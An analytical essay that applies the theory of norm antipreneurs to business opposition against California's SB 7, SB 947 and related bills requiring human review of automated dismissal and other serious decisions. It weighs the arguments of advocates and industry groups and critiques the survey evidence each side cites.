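# Norm antipreneurs and industry resistance to rules requiring human decisions

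## What norm antipreneurs are and what human-decision rules require

A norm antipreneur is an actor who defends an existing arrangement against a new norm. A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave. The term "antipreneur" comes from the study of international relations, as the counterpart of "norm entrepreneur", the usual name for someone who works to establish a new norm. The term is neutral. Business groups have taken this kind of role in a dispute over whether the law should require a person, and not only an artificial intelligence system, to make or check decisions that seriously affect others, such as dismissing a worker or refusing a loan.

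In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The bill would also have required employers to give workers detailed advance notice when they used AI in hiring and other employment decisions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *employment bills to watch in the next two weeks* (2025). Newsom wrote that he shared the bill author's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" and to restrictions he thought too broad, HR Dive reported. On 30 September 2026 he signed SB 947, a narrower bill on discipline and dismissal. The state's union federation sponsored it and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and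 potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

Both bills rest on a human-authority norm, the expectation that people keep the final say over decisions with serious effects on others. A human-decision requirement is the legal counterpart, a rule that a person must make, confirm or, on request, review a decision in which an automated system plays a part. The norm can exist without the legal requirement, as when a manager feels bound to meet an employee in person before firing them even though no statute demands it. A firm may also obey a statute when nobody there believes in its purpose.

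### The forms of a human-decision requirement

Most of these systems are more ordinary than the phrase "robo boss" suggests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 947* (2026) describes automated decision systems as typically predictive AI that produces simplified outputs, such as scores or recommendations, to assist or replace human judgement. For example, a warehouse's software might score each worker's pace and recommend dismissing the slowest. A manager might study a worker's file and overrule the recommendation. A busier manager might rubber-stamp the whole list, approving it without opening a single file. The software might also send the dismissal letters itself.

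Some rules ban only solely automated decisions, meaning decisions made without meaningful human involvement. SB 947 contains such a ban for discipline and dismissal. The effect of the ban depends on what counts as "meaningful". If a signature is enough, a busy manager can comply by signing whatever the software decides.

Mandatory confirmation is stricter, requiring a person to check the system's output before the firm acts on it. SB 947 also has a similar rule. When an employer relies primarily on an automated system, a human must corroborate the decision using relevant supporting information, so repeating the system's score is not enough. The employer must also notify workers and give them access to data, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law.

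Review on request lets software make the first decision. A bank could use it to reject a loan application, but an applicant who objected could insist that an employee consider the application afresh. This is cheaper for the bank, which needs reviewers only for the people who object. Applicants, however, have to know that software made the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

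Words like "solely" and "primarily" set a rule's trigger, which is the degree of reliance on a system at which a legal duty begins. They largely determine what the law does. Suppose a firm dismisses a hundred people in a year: five with no human involvement, forty after a manager has looked at a score and little else, and fifty-five after a fuller inquiry in which the score was one item among many. A duty triggered by sole reliance covers five of those dismissals, while one triggered by primary reliance covers forty-five. The firm could also avoid the sole-reliance duty entirely by having someone sign the five dismissal letters.

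### The norm life cycle and the resisters it left out

The standard account of how a new norm spreads dates from 1998, when the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a "norm life cycle" in three stages. During norm emergence, entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states that something they regard as natural is wrong. If enough states are persuaded, the norm passes a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink thought rarely happened before a third of all states had adopted it. They added that some adopters matter more than others. For example, a country that neither makes nor uses land mines adds little by renouncing them. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm because other governments have and they want legitimacy or esteem, often without any campaign at home. In the final stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm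 and follow it more or less automatically.

Their main illustration is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

By this measure the human-decision requirement is at an early stage, at least in American workplaces. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), issued by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote both California bills, called SB 947 the first law of its kind in the nation. With one state out of fifty, the norm is still emerging and far short of a tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink warned that many norms never get past this stage.

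*Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) argues that researchers did little with that warning. Early studies treated a norm's content as fixed and traced its spread, so they portrayed the governments receiving it as passive followers. Scholars mostly chose norms that Western liberals cherished, on human rights, arms control or the environment, and that had succeeded. They discussed resistance mainly when describing how it was defeated, which made defeat seem its natural outcome. Bloomfield sees this as selection bias, because scholars overlook norms that stay the same, although "no change" is an outcome that needs explaining too.

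Later scholars also studied opponents. Rodger Payne examined a campaign for global labour standards that largely failed because its opponents, mainly in developing countries, recast it as protectionism and as the North imposing its will on the South. Antje Wiener showed how the supposed followers of a norm reshape it by arguing about it. Bloomfield objects that in Wiener's account the parties already agree that something new is needed, and their argument always ends in a new norm. The theory had no settled place for actors who want to prevent any new norm and succeed.

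A more direct challenge came from Clifford Bob, who had studied the international battles over gun control and gay rights. He found that both camps built coalitions, sought out friendly forums and smeared each other, and he concluded that they were "rival entrepreneurs" who differed in their goals but hardly at all in their methods. Bloomfield accepts this for the cases Bob chose, where there were few international rules to defend, but thinks it does not hold where the status quo is entrenched. He therefore defines antipreneurs as actors who defend the entrenched normative status quo against challengers. Entrenchment can come from formal rules, such as treaties, court precedents and voting procedures, or from very long practice.

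Whaling shows why it matters whether a state is defending a rule or trying to change it. The International Whaling Commission can change its schedule, which sets quotas, only if three quarters of its members agree. Before 1982 the whaling states were defending the existing rules, and opponents of whaling had to recruit enough sympathetic governments to outvote them. They succeeded with 22 new members, which took the commission from 17 to 39, and the 1982 vote cut the commercial quota to zero. Japan's views stayed the same, but it now had to overturn a rule, in a commission that later grew to 89 members split about evenly. Bloomfield estimates that Japan would need some 45 recruits, but 45 would give it only about two thirds of the votes, because each recruit also enlarges the membership. It would need nearer 89, which strengthens his argument.

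Few actors are pure cases, so Bloomfield arranges the roles along a spectrum. Entrepreneurs who agree on the new norm and push for it together are at one end, followed by "competitor entrepreneurs", who want change but disagree about its content. Antipreneurs who resist without concession are at the far end. Close to them are "creative resisters", who concede some minimal change while defending the essentials of the old arrangement. Bloomfield takes this last idea from Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn's work on finance after the 2008 crash. Some global banks fought new regulation outright, with dire warnings and lavish campaign donations. Accounting firms and credit rating agencies were subtler and promoted their own "moral" financial products. The resulting reforms adjusted the market-based system without replacing it. The evidence did not settle whether the subtler firms had been partly persuaded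 or were only making tactical concessions.

### What defenders of the status quo have going for them

Bloomfield points out that a norm entrepreneur has to show both that the present arrangement is a moral problem and that the proposed norm would solve it, while an antipreneur can succeed by defeating either argument. The first is often easier to block. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, Bloomfield notes that most people favour what they already have and reconsider it only after it has failed badly, so an opponent can call the critics alarmist and expect to be heard. If the problem becomes undeniable, the opponent can attack the proposed solution instead. The new norm is untested, people have money and habits invested in the old one, and the changeover is certain to cause some disruption.

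Bloomfield adds tactical advantages to these strategic ones, and they depend on the institution. A norm gains strength as precedents accumulate, so an antipreneur can work to keep each new case from becoming a precedent. Institutions also have veto points, where one actor can stop a proposal that others support. The best known is the veto held by each permanent member of the UN Security Council. Antipreneurs can also delay. Opponents used delay against the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that outsiders may have to act when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities. They reopened debates that its supporters thought were closed and fought its funding in the UN's budget committee, where a modest 2007 request for staff and resources did not get through until 2010.

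Defenders of the status quo can still lose. Bloomfield calls their advantages "power-multipliers" and concedes that norm entrepreneurs sometimes beat powerful opponents, as they did with the treaty banning land mines, which the United States, China and Russia opposed. Crises also upset the balance between the two sides, and either side may exploit them.

This analysis may not fully carry over from diplomacy to a state legislature. Bloomfield relies heavily on the sparseness of international law, where custom and precedent fill the role that statutes fill domestically. A legislature can quickly settle what takes decades of state practice internationally, so preventing precedents for a norm should be a weaker tactic in Sacramento than at the United Nations. But domestic politics has many veto points. For example, the governor vetoed SB 7 after it had passed both chambers.

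The edited volume that followed, *Norm Antipreneurs and the Politics of Resistance to Global Normative Change* (Bloomfield and Scott, 2017), applied the concept to about a dozen cases, including cluster munitions, climate security and weapons in outer space. The collection is relevant to the study of business groups because it covers private actors as well as states and does not tie the antipreneur role to any political position. Campbell-Verduyn's chapter deals with finance, and another deals with sustainability standards in the palm oil trade. In the whaling chapter, Japan promotes a norm of "sustainable whaling" and its opponents are the resisters. The editors also left the distinction between entrepreneurs and antipreneurs open to dispute. In the title of their closing chapter, they ask whether the two are "chalk and cheese, or two faces of the same coin", which is the objection Bob raised.

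### Disputing the norm and disputing its reach

Newsom's veto message fits poorly with a theory of implacable resistance, since he agreed with the bill's aim. In *Things we lost in the fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish validity contestation, which is dispute over whether a norm is right at all, from applicatory contestation, which is dispute over which cases an accepted norm covers and what it requires in them. An employers' group would be contesting validity if it argued that software should be allowed to dismiss people on its own because it is fairer than managers. A group that accepted human control of dismissals but did not want a shift-scheduling tool to count as an automated decision system would be contesting application, as Newsom was when he complained about innocuous tools.

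In theory, arguments about how a norm applies leave the norm itself unquestioned and may even clarify it, whereas sustained attacks on its validity tend to weaken it. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) tested this on six cases in *International Norm Disputes* and found that it broadly held, but that a norm stays robust under arguments about its application only as long as those arguments do not become permanent. The cases include the prohibition of torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling and, from earlier centuries, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade.

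Most of those norms were well established before they were challenged, which weakens inferences from them to a norm that has barely started. Bloomfield had already made this objection in 2015. A new norm needs to be applied in order to grow, so an opponent can stunt it by agreeing with it in principle and disputing every application. A human-decision requirement looks especially vulnerable to this. Legislators can keep the principle but narrow the conditions that trigger it until hardly any real decision meets them, without anyone contesting the norm's validity.

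However, *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, an essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that even outright rejection can stabilize a norm. This is because actors who reject a norm nearly always explain why, and in doing so they acknowledge that it exists and give it a definite meaning. Trade associations may be doing something like this when they write long letters about how much human review is reasonable. The argument probably applies less to bills that die quietly in committee.

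Bloomfield prefers to sort actors by their intentions and gives less weight to the type of argument they use. That is sensible in principle, but intentions are hard to see, as the example of the accounting firms showed, and a lobbyist who wants no law at all has good reason to talk like someone who wants a better one. The changes a group requests to a bill's text are better evidence of its intentions than its expressions of sympathy.

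### Which side is defending the status quo?

All of this assumes that one can identify the status quo, which is hard to do with human-decision rules. Until recently, a person made practically every decision to fire an employee or turn away a borrower. Yet the law usually left firms free to hand such decisions to machines once machines could make them. When the legislature passed SB 7 in 2025, its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, complained in a statement from his office that there were "currently no safeguards" to keep machines from unjustly harming workers' livelihoods. Custom therefore favoured human decisions while the law allowed automated ones, and Bloomfield recognises that long practice can entrench a norm as well as formal rules can.

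Which side counts as the norm antipreneur depends on whether the baseline is custom or law. If it is custom, the usual labels are reversed. The unions are the antipreneurs because they defend the long-standing practice of bosses deciding dismissals themselves, which SB 947 writes into law, and the firms that delegate dismissal to software are the innovators. If the baseline is the law, employers are already free to choose how they make these decisions, and the Chamber of Commerce is defending that freedom against a bill that would remove part of it.

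The custom of humans making these decisions is weak evidence that anyone thought they should, because nothing else could make them. Bloomfield's example of a norm entrenched by practice alone, the old acceptance of wartime plunder, differs in that conquering armies could have chosen not to plunder. Still, such a norm may have existed without leaving a record. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that fully internalised norms are hard to detect precisely because nobody discusses them, so the lack of any mention of human decision-makers in law could mean either that there was no norm or that everyone took it for granted. People's reactions when firms first automated such decisions would be better evidence, since indignation would suggest that they already expected a human to decide.

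There may also be no established status quo for either side to defend. Automated management is new and little law covers it, so perhaps unions and employers are both promoting a rule for a situation that did not exist before. Bloomfield advises using Bob's model of rival entrepreneurs when no norm is entrenched. Under that model, business groups would gain no advantage from defending the status quo, and if they won, it would be because of money, access or better arguments.

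A warning from Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, applies to the choice among these readings. American officials who defended "enhanced interrogation" said that what they did was not torture, rather than that torture was acceptable. A scholar who describes the episode as the erosion of the norm against torture has therefore already decided that it was torture, which is what the officials disputed. Calling the Chamber of Commerce a defender of the status quo is a similar judgement, so it needs a stated baseline.

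For the study of legislation, the better baseline is the law in force when someone proposes to change it. That law has a date and a text, so researchers don't have to guess what employers and workers silently believed in 1990. This baseline also fits the mechanism behind Bloomfield's concept, because the existing law remains when a bill stalls. Under this baseline, an "antipreneur" is a defender of the legal freedom to automate, and the unions and legislators who want a human-decision requirement are the entrepreneurs. However, it draws attention to the bills that business groups oppose and away from the new practices that their members are meanwhile making normal.

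If the baseline were custom instead of law, the veto of SB 7 would count as a failure to protect an old norm rather than a successful block on a new one. Researchers would ask whether firms can dislodge a long-established expectation, and would look for the answer more in personnel offices than in legislative committees. The predicted advantages would also be split between the two sides. Unions would benefit from familiarity and could make employers explain why a machine should do what a person has always done, but they would still have to get a law through every veto point to protect what they had.

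The legal baseline changes with the law. Where a statute already restricts solely automated decisions, as in the European Union, a business group that wants to loosen the restriction is the challenger and has to win the votes. California's employers have been in that position on dismissals since 30 September 2026. Before then, they remained free of such a restriction if a bill stalled, but now SB 947 stays in force unless it is repealed.

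## The case for requiring a human decision

On 8 April 2026 Sen. Jerry McNerney told a California Senate committee that people "who apply judgment, context, and compassion" should make firing decisions. Ashley Hoffman, who spoke against his bill for the California Chamber of Commerce, did not reject the idea. "It's when, and it's how much," she said, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026). When and how much a person should be involved depends on why a person is needed. Advocates usually give several reasons together, but some of these justify having a person make every decision, while others justify only a reviewer whom people can call on. Some of the reasons would also weaken more than others if software came to make fewer mistakes than managers do, a possibility that advocates seldom discuss.

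### Facts the system did not record

Most of the unions' examples involve software that lacked a fact a person could have found by asking. In October 2025 nearly forty unions and advocacy groups urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 7, in a letter that the digital rights group EFF published as *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025). They wrote that drivers for Amazon Flex, a gig delivery service, had lost their work because of road works, traffic jams and locked apartment buildings, and that nurses who found shifts through apps had lost access after missing work because of illness or a broken-down car. The software may have recorded the late parcel or the absence correctly, but not the reason.

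Software can also misread what it does record. Shane Gusman of the Teamsters union told the Senate committee that vehicle monitoring equipment reports drivers as drowsy when they have only turned to watch someone who might step into the road. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes delivery van cameras that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers a bonus.

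The letter to Newsom gives no names, dates or counts. It makes such errors believable but does not show how common they are or whether managers working without software make fewer.

If unrecorded facts are the problem, the remedy is to have a person look beyond the file before a dismissal takes effect. This reviewer needs time and the freedom to question the worker, because the score alone adds nothing to what the software has already processed. The reviewer does not have to make the initial decision. In simple cases a form might even be enough. For example, a driver could enter that the gate was locked, and the software would then not count the delay.

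Better technology would weaken this argument more than any of the others. If a system had traffic data and gate logs and erred less often than managers, a manager's involvement could add mistakes. A person might still catch the occasional case that a generally better system gets wrong, but only by knowing when to overrule it. Experiments have tested whether human reviewers know this. Sometimes the software also has information the person lacks. Hoffman described a forklift driver whom sensors repeatedly flag for unsafe driving. The driver behaves while a manager watches, and the alerts resume once the manager leaves.

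The Assembly committee also quotes a bolder claim by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that predicting people's social behaviour accurately is "not a solvable technology problem". If they are right, software will never reliably forecast which workers will misbehave or quit. That is a reason to ban such forecasts altogether, since managers can't reliably predict this either. The claim has little bearing on software that records what workers have already done, such as by counting late parcels.

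### Someone to answer for the decision

At the same hearing Sen. Dave Cortese, a lawyer, asked how anyone could hold a machine to account if it reported that a driver fell asleep. A manager can testify under oath about what happened, and may turn out to be at fault. Cortese compared this with a recent crash at LaGuardia airport, after which investigators could ask what the pilots, the air traffic controller and the people on the ground had done. He wondered what they would do if all they had was the black box. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the state's union federation, accused employers of "taking no responsibility for the callous decisions of this unchecked technology".

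Some managers also worry about accountability. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Among those who used it, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, the most common complaint.

Hoffman replied that the law already provides for enforcement, because workers could still sue under another state law and obtain evidence from the employer, and courts often decide employment cases on circumstantial evidence. This answers the concern about compensation, since a company can pay damages whether or not a person made the decision. But Cortese also wanted someone who could give reasons. A company can produce a log of why the software recommended a dismissal even if nobody who works there judged that the worker deserved it.

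Anyone who wants reasons for decisions as well as compensation needs a named person to adopt each decision before it takes effect. Reviewing only the decisions that draw complaints is not enough. Requiring a signature is not enough either, because a manager who signs a hundred dismissals without reading them can take the blame for them but cannot explain them.

Accuracy makes little difference to this argument. If a system were wrong in only one dismissal in a thousand, far fewer people would need an answer, but each wrongly dismissed worker would have just as strong a claim to one. The disagreement is over what it means to answer for a decision. For someone who thinks it means only that somebody pays compensation, strict company liability is enough and a human decision is unnecessary, however bad the software is.

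### A hearing that can change the outcome

Cortese also appealed to due process, by which he meant an accused worker's right to a fair hearing. This concerns who hears the worker and whether that person can act on what they hear. *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from the European digital rights organisation EDRi, similarly says that human intervention under EU data protection law requires a person who can review, explain or alter the decision. It warns that, in practice, reviewers often come in late, with limited information, time and authority.

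An explanation alone is therefore not enough. A nurse who is told that she lost her shifts because of three absences learns the reason but gets no chance to reply that she was in hospital. Access to a person may not be enough either. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists among the year's new laws AB 1609, which requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, but that representative may have no power to change anything. Another law on the list, AB 1979, keeps licensed professionals as the decision-makers in clinical practice. That is more than a right to a hearing requires, because a hearing can come after software has made the first decision.

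Health insurance appeals give some idea of what a reviewer with real power can do. In a presentation to American state legislators who work on insurance, Carroll (2025) cited figures from the health research organisation KFF on Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 96 were reversed on appeal and about 883 were never appealed, so review on request may reach few people. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 81.7%, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures also combine refusals by software with refusals by staff.

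Workers with union contracts and many public employees have a right to a hearing, but most private employees in the United States work at will, so a human boss may dismiss them without one. Cortese described the right as something workers had always had, but for at-will employees it would be a new protection. One could reasonably ask why it should apply only when software is involved.

Advocates want hearings to do more than catch errors, a purpose that matters less as software improves. McNerney spoke of compassion, and Gonzalez spoke of "the dignity of work" in a later statement from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. If software correctly reports that a worker was late four times, a manager who learns that her father was dying may still decide to keep her on. A more accurate count would not settle whether to forgive her. Programmers could write some leniency into the software, and managers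 may save their mercy for people they like. The remaining argument is that people facing a serious loss should be able to plead with someone who might change their mind. This argument is about respect, so a low error rate can't refute it.

### Control that is hard to win back

McNerney's slogan for his bill was that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". European groups have explained in more detail how people might lose control, in response to a European Commission proposal to let companies treat a solely automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), which sets out the Austrian Chamber of Labour's position on behalf of workers and consumers, warns that the proposal "opens the floodgates". EDRi objects that a company could design a service around automated decisions from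 the start and later cite that design as proof that automation was necessary.

The same could happen to a company's staff, through steps that might each look sensible on their own. A bank that automates its loan refusals needs fewer loan officers. When they leave, the bank loses much of the knowledge it needs to check the software, and returning to human decisions would mean hiring and training people again.

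Review on request would do little to prevent this, because nearly all decisions would remain automated. Explanations would do even less. The argument supports a general limit on automation, such as the EU's existing ban with exceptions, which AK Europa wants to keep. It could also support requiring organisations to have enough human decision-makers to manage without the software.

Greater accuracy could make this argument stronger, because people tend to check a tool less when they trust it. ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports that 80% of managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions let it make those decisions without supervision at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those who had no confidence in it. Managers' confidence may not reflect the software's accuracy, but a good record would tend to make them more confident.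 If the software later deteriorated, or its owner gave it different aims, fewer people would be checking it closely enough to notice.

EDRi and AK Europa are making a forecast, however, based more on legal reasoning than on cases of companies that tried to go back and failed. Companies do sometimes change course. The Assembly committee reports that Amazon decided in 2015 against automating its hiring after finding that its system excluded women. But Amazon had not yet handed hiring over to the system, which made stopping much easier.

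### How often software decides alone

How urgently a human decision needs to be required depends on how many decisions firms already leave to software. On this point, advocates usually cite one survey, as they did in the letter to Newsom, in testimony on SB 947 and in a submission that the Assembly committee quoted. As they describe it, 60% of managers use AI for major decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it decide without human input.

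The source is *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, published by Resume Builder, a website for job seekers. The polling platform Pollfish questioned 1,342 American managers online, starting on 24 June 2025. They had to be at least 25, have at least an associate degree and a household income of $75,000 or more, and supervise people at a company with more than 11 employees. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about their staff, which is where the 60% comes from. Some 5% let AI decide without human input "all the time", 16% "often" and 24% "sometimes".

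The letter to Newsom gives the one-fifth figure as "20 percent of managers". If the figure covers only managers who use AI on their staff, as the union federation's witness told the Senate committee, it equals about 13% of everyone surveyed. The advocates also left out managers who "sometimes" let AI decide. Including them would have raised the 20% to 45%.

A bigger difficulty is that Resume Builder asked about uses ranging from training materials (97%) to terminations (64%) but did not break down by type the decisions that AI made alone. A manager who often let ChatGPT choose a training plan could have answered truthfully and been counted in the fifth. Nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, so many of them presumably read it first. The survey therefore doesn't establish that a fifth of these managers let software fire people. *Survey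 of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a post on the employment law blog Law and the Workplace, also introduced the results cautiously, with the words "if a recent survey is to be believed".

In the ResumeTemplates.com survey from July 2026, 43% of managers said they let AI make layoff decisions with no human review at least occasionally, and 17% said they did so often or all the time. But all 1,000 respondents worked at companies with more than 500 employees and already used AI for decisions about their staff, so the results don't show how common the practice is among managers generally. The 43% figure is also a little hard to believe. Only 59% used AI to help decide layoffs at all, so nearly three quarters of that group would have let it act alone at some point. Some respondents may have been thinking of cases where they accepted its advice.

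Survey results on hiring differ even more. In a survey by the careers company Resume Genius, 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. In one by MyPerfectResume, 65% said that AI automatically rejected applicants before a person saw them, as O'Bannon reports in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. If a filter discards applications that lack a required licence, it rejects people automatically, but a manager who wrote the rule may feel that a human made the decision. In the Resume Genius survey, 19% said that AI screened out some candidates using rules set by humans.

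The OECD has a better sample but asked a different question. It found that 90% of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, counting software that only collects data. Across the six countries, 14% of managers said their firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance. The OECD's published summary doesn't report how often those tools acted without a person.

Insurance regulators in sixteen American states used their legal authority over companies to survey 93 health insurers about AI, and Humphreys (2025) summarised the answers in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. Of the 76 insurers that sold individual health plans, 52 reported AI for approving treatment in advance under those plans, and nine reported it for denying treatment. Both counts appear to include insurers that were still planning or exploring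 such uses, judging by the fuller report by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Most of these insurers still seem more willing to let software help approve treatment than help deny it. They may believe that a person should make a refusal, or they may fear lawsuits. Some may be obeying laws such as California's SB 1120 of 2024, which bars AI tools from replacing a health care provider's decision.

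## The industry case from cost, innovation and competitiveness

The business groups that fought SB 947 argued that human review costs too much, that the bill would cover harmless software, that California's firms would fall behind and that other rules already dealt with the problem. They did not argue that software should dismiss people on its own. Most of their four objections are claims of fact, so evidence could count against them.

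### Who opposed the bills

In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed about fifty opponents of SB 947, not counting repeated entries. Most were trade associations, including those for builders, grocers, farmers, landlords and cinemas. Uber and Lyft were the only individual companies. The registered supporters included unions and the California Working Families Party, but no companies.

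About a quarter of the opponents were public bodies or associations of public officials, including Fresno and Kern counties, the League of California Cities and the Association of California School Administrators. Hospitals opposed the bill through the business coalition, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

Public employers objected to SB 947 because it covered them too. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) quoted cities and counties as saying that the bill would pull personnel and computing staff away from their main work while federal support was shrinking. They complained that they had seen no specific examples of public agencies misusing these systems, and added that union contracts already let their staff appeal personnel decisions. The point about appeals is a good one, because a county employee who can already appeal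 a dismissal to a human gains less from the bill than a warehouse worker who can't. Counties have no shareholders and few rivals, so profit can't explain their opposition, although they would have to pay for the reviews.

Uber and Lyft had more at stake than most because the bill also covered "deactivation", or cutting a driver off from an app. They told the Senate committee that Proposition 22, which California voters had approved, already provided for appeals. A 2025 law, AB 1340, also allowed drivers to unionise and bargain over the deactivation process, and the companies said SB 947 would replace that bargaining with fixed rules. They also objected to a ban on relying mainly on customer ratings, which the June version of the bill no longer contained.

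The courts also opposed AB 1018, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would regulate automated decisions in employment, housing, credit, health care and criminal justice. The Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* of September 2025 endorsed the aim that people should "not abdicate their role as decisionmakers to automated systems", but urged senators to vote no unless they excluded the courts from the bill. Judges use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and the law already requires them to consider a scoring tool's recommendation in sex offender cases.

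### Efficiency

Firms buy automated decision systems because software can apply the same criteria to thousands of cases faster than staff can. If people have a right to a human decision, the firm must run a second process alongside the software, which takes time and money even when the software was right. Opponents conclude that a broad requirement for human decisions would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that the law should require them only for a few high-risk decisions.

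The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) developed this argument in a letter against AB 1018, which at that point would have let people opt out of automated decisions. CalChamber (2025) said that a staffing agency's search can return thousands of résumés, and that some jobs, such as substitute teacher or emergency room nurse, need filling at once. It argued that recruiters would have no time to read the applications of people who had opted out, so those people would miss the job. It also predicted that small firms could not run two processes and would give up the software, losing ground to larger firms.

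This argument is persuasive for hiring, where an agency may reject hundreds of people for every one it places, but much less so for dismissal, because employers dismiss far fewer people than they turn down and rarely need to do it within the hour. Another of CalChamber's examples was a factory camera that stops the machinery when a worker has no helmet. A rule about dismissals would still allow this, and a manager could consider discipline afterwards.

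The coalition's main complaint about SB 947 was that it was disproportionate. The March 2026 version required an independent investigation whenever a system "assisted" with a disciplinary decision, which the coalition said applied equally whether the software informed 1% or 99% of the decision. If three colleagues saw a worker steal and the manager also glanced at an automated attendance score, the score could have triggered a full investigation and a written notice. Legislators later limited the requirement to decisions that relied primarily on the system, which removed most of this problem.

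The change did not fully address Ashley Hoffman's example of the forklift driver who behaves only when a manager is watching. In that case, sensors supply nearly all the evidence, so the employer would be relying primarily on the system and might find nothing to corroborate it. A co-worker might still provide corroboration, since the March text accepted witness interviews and peer reviews. Hoffman told senators that such monitoring tools had reduced workplace incidents, according to the CalMatters transcript, but gave no figures.

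The opponents' letters contain little about what reviews cost. In its September request for a veto of SB 7, CalChamber (2025) estimated that answering a worker's request for data would take "dozens of hours" of staff or lawyers' time, but it did not price the review of a dismissal. The Judicial Council put the cost of complying with AB 1018 at $200 million to $300 million a year, and the cost of the extra work if courts stopped using the tools at $120 million to more than $200 million. On those figures, the courts might save money by abandoning the software. CalChamber had warned of this when it called the opt-out right "a de facto ban on the technology". However, AB 1018 also required audits and notices, and the council did not say how much of its estimate was for human involvement.

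Employers could test the efficiency argument by recording how long each review takes and how often it prevents a mistaken dismissal. The argument would fail for dismissals if reviews cost less than the mistakes they prevented, including the cost of replacing workers and defending lawsuits.

### Innovation and human bias

Another argument is that the bills' definitions are too broad. If a law covers any software that helps a person decide, it covers a great deal of ordinary software. Firms that fear penalties will avoid these tools, and developers will invest less in them. Managers will then go on deciding unaided, and their prejudices will remain a major source of the unfair decisions the law was meant to prevent.

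SB 947 counts software that only helps a person decide as an automated decision system if its scores or recommendations "materially" affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. CalChamber had warned that similar wording in AB 1018 would cover an appointment calendar. That seems doubtful, since a plain calendar doesn't score or recommend anything. But a program that ranks workers for shifts would probably count, even though few people would think of it as a boss.

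Careful drafting could remove much of this difficulty. SHRM (2025), an association of human resources professionals, asked Newsom to veto SB 7 but also proposed that legislators qualify "assisting" with a word such as "substantially", "materially" or "meaningfully". That would exempt trivial uses but make the law somewhat less certain, because employers would have to judge when a score had "meaningfully" assisted a decision. SHRM had complained that the existing wording already forced employers into costly legal analysis.

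CalChamber argued that automated decisions can be more "transparent and traceable" than human ones, which makes bias easier to find and correct. An opt-out, it said, would return people to a "human decisionmaking process we know to be historically fraught with bias". This argument disputes the norm's validity as well as its reach, because a right to a manager's decision may harm the people who use it if software treats them more fairly than managers do.

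The bias argument is strongest against rules that let people avoid the software altogether, whereas SB 947 still lets managers use the score. A prejudiced reviewer could do harm by finding excuses for favoured workers and confirming the score for everyone else. But the employer would keep the tool and the record that CalChamber says makes bias easier to detect.

CalChamber's coalition also objected to giving dismissed workers the system's raw data and outputs, the vendor's name and any impact assessments (studies of a system's likely effects). Its reasons included the confidentiality of witnesses and of legal advice. But if only the employer can trace a decision, the worker has to take the employer's word that the software was fair.

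CalChamber also argued that opt-outs may make some systems more biased. Systems such as fraud detectors keep learning from new cases, and if educated people opt out more often than others, the remaining data will represent the population less well. This could happen, but a firm can keep a case in its training data even when a person decides it, so the effect depends on how the firm handles its records.

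The prediction of a chilling effect can be tested once SB 947's requirements begin on 1 July 2027. If California employers then keep adopting such tools as quickly as employers elsewhere, the prediction will look wrong, at least for a law of this kind. SHRM's *California Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Talking Points* provides a rough national baseline, reporting that 43% of human resources professionals said in 2025 that their organisations used AI for personnel work. Testing the claim about bias would mean comparing how software alone, managers alone and managers assisted by software treat similar workers. The claim would fail if the software alone proved no fairer than the managers who use it.

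### Competitiveness

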